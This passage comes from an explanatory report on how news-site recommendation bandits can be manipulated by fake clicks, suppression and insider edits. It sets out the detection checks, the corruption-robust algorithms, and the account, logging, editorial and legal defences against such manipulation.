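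| Randomly served traffic | Edits to the bandit's rewards alone; suppression by fake accounts that have left | Fake visitors who are still active; an interceptor who alters both sets of responses |
| Reading time and return visits | Simple bots, and web pages that open articles without the reader's knowledge | Most missing clicks; organised readers who read the article |
| Accounts acting together | Fake accounts; apps or malware that use many readers' accounts | Insider edits; one infected device |
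| Changes outside the target group | Edited rewards, if different kinds of reader share a bandit | Attacks on a bandit that serves one segment |
| Independent copies and server data | An insider or intruder who edits the main log | Fake accounts and organised readers; anyone who controls every copy |

None of these checks reliably detects a supplier who rewrites a headline, because the clicks that follow are genuine. The site needs a record of headline changes to detect this.

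### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a site checks 10,000 pairs of an article and a segment each day, and five of them are manipulated. The check catches 90% of manipulated pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

$$5 \times 0.90 = 4.5 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false alarms}.$$

Only about one alarm in 23 is real. The site would still get about 100 alarms on a day with no manipulation, so the number of alarms is almost useless for telling whether an attack is under way.

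Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. In *Clicktok*, Nagaraja and Shah (2019) detected about 81% of fake advertising clicks in low-rate attacks, with 110 false alarms per 100,000 clicks. Those rates are for individual clicks, but if a check on pairs had the same rates, it would produce about 4 true alarms and 11 false ones.

Flagging a pair only when a second check agrees can also help. If the second check has the original 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, both checks will flag about four manipulated pairs and one genuine pair. In practice the errors will overlap, because a breaking story can trigger several checks. If a fifth of the first check's false alarms also fail the second, 20 genuine pairs will still be flagged.

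An editor should treat the alarms on the list as possible attacks to review. Reviewing all 104 at ten minutes each would take over 17 hours, so the editor should start with those that could do the most harm, such as one segment almost never seeing an article about a voting deadline. The editor can place that article by hand while engineers investigate. They can also show it to a random tenth of the segment's visitors, which would produce 660 responses in under an hour at 200,000 visits a day.

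If a site automatically demoted flagged articles, someone could get an opponent's article demoted by making its clicks look false. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation study of coordinated content, recommends responding to signs of coordination with an audit, a search for other evidence or graded restrictions. Its experiments assumed error-free signals of coordination, which a real site won't have. Recording the outcome of each review would show a publisher how often its alarms are false.

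### Breaking news, popular links and organised supporters

Breaking news is hard to check because a new article has little history and its click rate can change within minutes. A surge that spans most segments and also appears in random traffic is probably genuine. A surge in one segment is more suspicious, though local news, such as a flood, could also cause it.

When a popular account shares a link, thousands of new visitors may arrive at once, read briefly and never return. Most go straight to the article, so they don't affect a bandit that counts only clicks on its own recommendations. The site should separate these visits from the rest of the log before running the checks, because otherwise the visits will look like an attack.

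False activity can also promote genuine material. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, some of which amplified real US citizens, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Likewise, false clicks on a news article do not prove that its author or the politician it favours was involved.

Organised supporters are the hardest case because they may pass every check. If a party asks its members to read an article and they do, they behave much like people who heard about it from a friend. *CoSimRec* notes that civic campaigns, fans and emergency responders also coordinate, and recommends comparing error rates across communities. If one party relies more on newsletters than its rival, a check for coordination could penalise its supporters more often.

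Opening an article only to raise its rank is arguably manipulation. The bandit uses each click to predict what similar readers want, so these clicks make its predictions worse for everyone else in the segment.

A reasonable rule is to accept one click from a person who goes on to read the article, even if a party asked for the click, and to treat repeated clicks or clicks without reading as suspect. The publisher can also test, without judging motives, whether the supporters' clicks predict other readers' behaviour. If a campaign raises an article's click rate to 8% but randomly chosen other readers in the segment click only 4% of the time, the 4% rate is the better guide to what those readers want. A publisher should announce such a rule before an election and apply it to every party.

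## Limiting what false feedback can do

No check on a click log catches all false feedback, so some will reach the ranking. A publisher can reduce the damage by choosing an algorithm that tolerates a limited amount of false feedback and by restricting the effect of any one account, record or ranking change.

### Wider ranges for each article

The simplest robust method widens the uncertainty around each article's click rate to allow for false feedback. If false feedback changes an article's recorded rewards by at most $C$ in total (the corruption budget), it can shift an average over $n$ showings by at most about $C/n$. The 22 false clicks that lifted article B moved its estimate by about 2 percentage points over 1,000 showings, but would have moved it by about 0.2 points over 10,000.

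Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, built this allowance into an algorithm that shows all articles in turn and drops one when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. Without the allowance, a few false responses at the start can make the algorithm drop the best article for good. The widened range is

$$\hat\mu_a \pm \left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n_a}} + \frac{C}{n_a}\right),$$

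where $\hat\mu_a$ is the article's click rate so far, $n_a$ the number of times the site has shown it, $K$ the number of articles, $T$ the number of visits and $\delta$ the risk of error that the site accepts. The square root covers ordinary chance and $C/n_a$ covers false feedback. If $C$ is at least as large as the real amount of cheating, the best article survives with probability at least $1-\delta$.

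The allowance also helps against suppression. In the earlier example, 1,000 false visits without a click cut article A's click rate from 6% to 3%. Each counts 0.06 towards the budget, so $C$ is 60. Suppose the site ranks articles by the top of their ranges and, for simplicity, ignores ordinary chance. A then scores 3% plus 60/2,000, or 6%, and B scores 4% plus 60/1,000, or 10%. B gets the slot, but its allowance shrinks with every showing. After 2,000 more showings, B's score falls to 6%, A returns, and genuine readers' clicks keep it there. Keeping A out of the slot permanently would now take more than 2,000 false visits instead of 501.

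### What the allowance costs

The site loses clicks by using this protection even when nobody gives false feedback. With $C = 60$, it has to show B about 3,000 times before B's score falls to A's true click rate, and it loses an average of 0.02 clicks each time, or about 60 in total. In general, the site loses up to about $C$ clicks on each weaker article. If ten new articles enter a segment's pool each day, the site could lose up to 600 clicks a day in that segment.

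Learning also slows down. With ordinary 95% ranges, which are much narrower than those in the theorem, the site needs to show A and B about 1,900 times each to establish that A beats B. Allowing for 22 false clicks raises this to about 5,400. The table shows how long that takes if a segment's visits are spread evenly over 20 articles.

| Segment's visits per day | No allowance | Allowance for 22 false clicks |
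|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 20,000 | 1.9 days | 5.4 days |
| 2,000 | 19 days | 54 days |

In the two smaller segments, both articles would be old before the site could rank them with confidence. Dividing readers into segments lengthens this delay, because an attacker can direct all of the false feedback at one segment and the site doesn't know which. With ten segments, the site must therefore allow for the full amount of false feedback in each, although each has only a tenth of the traffic.

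### When the amount of cheating is unknown

A publisher rarely knows $C$, so Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the algorithm side by side, with copy $\ell$ handling a visit with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A million visits require about 20 copies. The tenth handles about one visit in 1,024, so 1,000 fake visits would reach it about once. The rarely used copies learn slowly but receive almost no false feedback, and when one of them drops an article, every copy used more often drops it too.

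The guaranteed limit on regret is of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^\star}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^\star$ is the best article and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between its click rate and article $a$'s. At news click rates this is a weak promise. With 20 articles, gaps of 2 percentage points and $C = 22$, the corruption term exceeds 400,000 clicks before the logarithms, while a million visits at a 6% click rate produce only 60,000. The formula is useful for showing how losses grow, not for predicting them.

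Some loss is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two articles, one that every reader clicks on and one that nobody does. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ visits, the site can only guess between them and loses an average of half a click on each of those visits.

Golrezaei and colleagues adapted both ideas to ranked lists. A ranking can't drop a product, so once there is strong enough evidence that customers prefer one product to another, their algorithms rank the preferred one higher from then on. Fake-Aware Ranking assumes that the platform knows the number of fake users, $F$, and widens each range in proportion to it. Its regret is of order $\log T + F$.

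They designed Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning for an unknown $F$. It runs $\log_2 T$ levels like the copies described above. Each preference that a slow level establishes passes to all the faster ones. Some customer feedback from fast levels also passes to slow ones, which would otherwise take too long to learn. Regret is of order $F\log T$, so in theory not knowing $F$ multiplies regret by a factor that grows with the logarithm of traffic. In their simulations on artificial data, however, this algorithm did better than the one that knew $F$.

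### Contextual bandits

Those algorithms learn one ranking for everybody. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, protected a close relative of LinUCB by giving less weight to responses that could move its estimates a lot. A response in context $x$ gets the weight

$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}}\right\}.$$

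The square root is the uncertainty measure LinUCB uses for its bonus, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the site lowers if it expects more cheating. In a simple case with one article, one kind of reader and $\tau = 0.1$, the first response to a new article counts a tenth as much as usual, and responses reach full weight after about 180 showings. The algorithm can't distinguish false clicks from genuine ones, so it learns more slowly from both early on, when a false click would do the most harm.

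The resulting regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of coefficients that the bandit learns, $T$ is the number of visits and $C$ is the corruption budget. The term $d\sqrt T$ is the price of learning without any attack, and $dC$ is the extra loss from false feedback. Earlier methods multiplied $C$ by $\sqrt T$, so each unit of false feedback did more damage on a busier site. No algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

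With $d = 6$, the length of Yahoo's reader description, and a million visits, $d\sqrt T$ is 6,000 and 22 units of corruption add $dC = 132$. The two terms are equal when $C = \sqrt T = 1{,}000$. But Yahoo learned separate coefficients for each article, so a pool of 20 articles would make $d = 120$ and both terms 20 times as large.

If $C$ is unknown, He and colleagues set the threshold as though $C$ were $\sqrt T$. Regret then stays near $d\sqrt T$ as long as the real $C$ is at most $\sqrt T$. If $C$ is larger, regret can grow in proportion to traffic. They prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has essentially the same weakness.

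This limit matters at realistic segment sizes. In the small segment with 2,000 records, $\sqrt T$ is about 45, and the 22 false clicks used up only 21 units. In the segment with 100,000 records, $\sqrt T$ is about 316, but the 1,064 false clicks needed used up about 1,020 units. The number of false clicks needed grew in proportion to traffic, while the tolerance grew only with the square root of traffic. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the constants, but it suggests that robust learning alone won't stop an attacker who controls a steady share of a segment's visits.

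These bounds cover only false rewards. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) is unusual in also considering an attacker who changes the contexts before they reach the bandit. It assumes a limit on the total distance between the true and false contexts.

### Attackers who see the article first

Lykouris and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how likely each article is to appear but must decide on any changes to the feedback before the algorithm picks an article. A fake visitor to a news site knows more, because the page shows the article before the visitor decides whether to click. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studied this kind of attacker, who also knows the true appeal of every option. The guarantee from He and colleagues covers such attackers too.

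*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference between an attacker who acts before the article is chosen and one who acts after seeing it amounts to two ways of measuring corruption. The measure for the first attacker, $C_\infty$, adds up the largest change planned for any article on each visit, while the measure for the second, $C$, adds up only the changes the attacker makes.

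Suppose random exploration shows B on one visit in 200. Fake visitors click on B when it appears and otherwise behave like genuine readers, so they need about 4,400 visits to deliver 22 false clicks. $C_\infty$ is about 4,200 because it includes the planned click on B for every visit, even when B is not shown, while $C$ is 21 because it includes only the visits that show B. A guarantee that tolerates a large $C_\infty$ can therefore cover very few false clicks on a rarely shown article.

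For linear bandits with a fixed set of options, Liu and colleagues found that the best possible extra regret is of order $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ under the measure $C_\infty$ and $dC$ under the measure $C$. They also proved that no deterministic algorithm, including LinUCB, can achieve the $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ result, because an attacker can predict its choices. A randomized algorithm can achieve it only if it draws its options in the right proportions.

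Not knowing the attacker's budget weakens the guarantee more when the attacker can see which option the algorithm chose. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) studied such attackers in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, using bandits without contexts. With $K$ options and a known budget $C$, their algorithm limits the extra regret to order $KC$. One for an unknown budget has a limit of order $KC^2$, so doubling the false feedback quadruples the limit.

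According to the newest result, rarely shown options can be especially vulnerable to false feedback because some bandits divide each reward by the chance of showing that option, to compensate for seeing it less often. If an article appears on one visit in 200, a single false click counts as 200. An attacker can wait for those visits and do nothing on the others.

Instead of dividing rewards by display probabilities, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, separately limit how strongly each option's estimate can respond. The regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$, even if the rewards keep changing, as an article's appeal does. The algorithm has to know $C$ and $T$ in advance, and its options are fixed, whereas a home page's pool of articles changes. An auditor should therefore ask whether the site's bandit divides rewards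 by display probabilities and whether it caps the result.

### What recent papers add

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) broadly test an algorithm on real datasets in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*. The algorithm splits an item's responses into random groups, takes the median of each group, averages the medians and converts the result back into a click rate. A few false responses can't change a group's median if most of the group is genuine.

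Researchers tested algorithms that ranked 529 Philadelphia pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 films and 500 musicians in lists of ten. Over 40,000 visits, they reversed all the observed responses on up to 25% of visits, always at the start. The new method had the lowest regret on restaurants and films at every corruption level from 5% to 25%. On musicians, it had the lowest regret at levels up to 15%, but an older robust method did slightly better from 20% upward. One algorithm that did very well on clean data performed worst when corruption exceeded 5%.

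There is reason for caution in applying the good results to news, because they come from a test far shorter than the theory covers. The theory requires $10C$ responses per item before normal ranking starts. At 5% corruption, $C$ is 2,000, so the algorithm would set aside 20,000 visits for each of the 529 restaurants, or about 10.6 million visits in all.

The click probabilities also came from star ratings. At a news click rate of 4%, only about one in 630,000 groups of 11 responses would contain a majority of clicks, so the median would be zero for nearly every group, whether the article was popular or not. The larger groups that the theory requires would make this worse. The method doesn't look suitable for ordinary home-page clicks without changes.

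*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tested the wider ranges in a simulation with limited resources. The attack lowered rewards and raised apparent resource use on up to 1,000 of 20,000 rounds. Without an attack, regret was 0.76% for both the ordinary and robust methods. At the highest level of attack, it rose to 2.01% for the ordinary method and 1.33% for the robust one. The robust method prevented a little over half of the added loss, but it was given a correct upper limit on the corruption.

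Other work makes robustness practical for more kinds of system. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (2026) handle both false feedback and genuine but extreme values, with an amount of computation per visit that doesn't grow as the log gets longer. This suits a site that rewards time spent on an article, because reading times can be extreme, while clicks never are. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) extend guarantees under false rewards to general prediction models, including nonlinear ones. Their framework refits the model only about as many times as the logarithm of the number of visits, but it normally assumes that the mix of readers stays the same.

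All these regret bounds measure lost clicks, not which readers see which articles. If profiles of two rival candidates are equally popular, the site loses no clicks by hiding one of them. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* comes closest to addressing the political problem because its algorithms may favour one option over another only when there is enough data to establish that it has a higher expected reward in that context. Equally popular profiles would keep equal chances of appearing to every kind of reader.

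To preserve this fairness under attack, the linear version extends its initial random phase in proportion to $C$ and adds a margin proportional to $C/t$ to each later comparison, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. Its regret is of order $\log^2 T + C$, the best possible under this fairness rule. The site must know $C$, and a publisher would have to accept a definition of fairness based on equal click rates rather than editorial importance. The tests used simulations and a wine-selling exercise based partly on real data.

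### Caps, verified clicks and protected logs

Most robust methods need a value for $C$, which limits outside the algorithm can supply. Suppose the site counts one response per account for each article, recording a click if the reader ever clicked and a non-click otherwise. An attacker with 200 accounts can then change that article's rewards by at most 200. If the publisher can estimate how many fake accounts get past its registration checks, it can estimate $C$.

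With this cap, the 501 false non-clicks that pushed A below B would have to come from 501 accounts instead of one program. The cap does little against a party with thousands of willing supporters, and it discards genuine evidence from readers who pass over the same headline several times.

Per-account caps can't limit anonymous visitors, who have no accounts. A site could exclude their visits from the data the bandit learns from, but with less data, each false click has more influence. If four fifths of visits are anonymous, B's 1,000 showings become 200, and lifting it above A takes five false clicks instead of 22. Excluding anonymous visits therefore helps only if a click from a registered account is more than about four times as hard to fake as an anonymous one.

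The site can also attach a one-time code to each displayed headline and count a click only when that code comes back. This stops programs from sending clicks on articles they were never shown and stops most hostile web pages from recording views in a reader's name. A bot that loads the real home page still gets valid codes, but if B appears only through exploration on one visit in 200, the bot needs those 4,400 visits to deliver 22 clicks.

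The site can protect contexts by keeping reading histories on its own servers instead of in cookies, and by limiting how far one day's reading can move a profile towards another segment. That limit also makes profiles adjust more slowly when a reader's interests really change.

To protect against insiders, the bandit should learn only from a log where its operators can add records but can't change existing ones. The site should also keep the individual records after training. LinUCB's tables are sums over these records, so an engineer who identifies a fake account can subtract its contributions exactly and recalculate the ranking.

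### Editors as a safeguard

Editorial controls limit the harm even when the bandit's estimates are wrong. At The New York Times, editors curate the pool of stories an algorithm chooses from, and they can pin a story or guarantee it a minimum amount of exposure. Curating the pool stops false clicks from promoting an article that no editor approved, and pinning a story keeps it in position regardless of the clicks recorded.

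An exposure minimum is especially useful against suppression because it keeps genuine responses coming in. Suppose false non-clicks have hidden article A from a segment with 200,000 daily visits, and the fake visitors have since stopped. If editors guarantee A 20% of those visits, it appears 40,000 times a day. It then takes about 36 minutes to get the 1,000 genuine showings that bring A's estimate back up to B's, compared with a full day under random exploration on a tenth of visits.

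The guaranteed minimum of showings has to apply in every segment, because otherwise readers in other segments could use it up while one political audience saw none. It should also be a share of visits or a count that excludes suspected bots, since fake visitors can exhaust a fixed number of page loads.

In the 2025 study at Aftenposten, a Schibsted newspaper, the model of each subscriber's past behaviour supplied only a fifth of an article's score, so a falsified reading history could only partly change the ranking. False clicks could change it more, because most of the rest of the score also came from reader behaviour.

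Both newspapers built these controls for editorial reasons, and neither account reports a test against false feedback, so their value as defences is only inferred from how they work. A publisher could check it by running the offline test with invented clicks twice, once with the controls on and once with them off. The controls also give insiders a direct way to change the page, so the site should record who uses them and require a second person's approval for changes that affect only one segment.

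### Duties in law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, the law behind the TikTok inquiry, places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. These platforms must reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The duties generally don't apply to a newspaper's own site, because the Act defines a platform as a service that stores and distributes information at its users' request, and a newspaper publishes its own articles. Having a comment section doesn't make the site a platform, since the Act's introductory text treats it as a minor feature. A social network that recommends the same articles can be covered.

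A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signs of social media influence if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. The rule applies to misrepresenting influence for a commercial purpose, so it does not seem to cover false clicks that a campaign sends to a newspaper's home page. Breaking into the site or using stolen accounts may still violate computer-crime law.

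South Korea's criminal code goes further, making it a crime punishable by up to five years in prison to obstruct a business by feeding false information or improper commands into its computers. Courts convicted Druking of this kind of offence, and the victim can be a publisher as well as a portal.

China's rules address false feedback most directly. Regulations in force since 2020 forbid users, content producers and platforms to falsify traffic, by hand or with software. Rules from 2022 also bar recommendation services from using algorithms to fake likes, comments or shares, or to manipulate rankings in order to influence public opinion.

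The American and South Korean provisions punish the manipulator but don't require publishers to make their recommenders robust. So in Europe and the United States, publishers can choose whether to adopt most of the defences below.

### Matching defences to routes of access

| Defence | Routes it blocks or limits | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ranges or lower weights for uncertain responses | Fake accounts, organised readers and altered rewards, up to the assumed budget | Larger attacks; false contexts; direct changes to scores | Slower learning, worst for new articles and small segments |
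| One counted response per account and article | Fake accounts and bots; infected devices | Many accounts; organised readers | Less genuine data; no direct use for anonymous visits |
| Learning only from registered readers | Anonymous bots | Bought or stolen accounts; organised readers | A smaller record, which each remaining false click affects more |
| One-time code for each displayed headline | Unprompted clicks; most hostile web pages | Bots that load the real page; malware on the device | Engineering work; some lost genuine clicks |
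| HTTPS and few companies with decrypted data | Outside interceptors | Anyone who controls the decryption point | Upkeep; fewer outside services |
| Reading histories on the site's servers, with limits on daily change | Malware that alters cookies; sudden moves between segments | Patient false reading; insiders | Storage and privacy duties; slower response to new interests |
| Protected log and removable records | Insiders and intruders who edit rewards | Anyone who controls every copy or can change scores directly | Storage; separate administrators |
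| Curated pool and pinned stories | Promotion of unapproved articles; any false feedback on pinned positions | Promotion within the pool; insiders with editing rights | Editors' time; less personalisation |
| Exposure minimum in every segment | Suppression by fake accounts, organised readers or edited rewards | Promotion; insiders who can remove the minimum | Showings for articles that readers may ignore |
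| Approval and a record of headline changes | Article suppliers who rewrite text to gain rank | Text written for the algorithm before first publication | Slower corrections |
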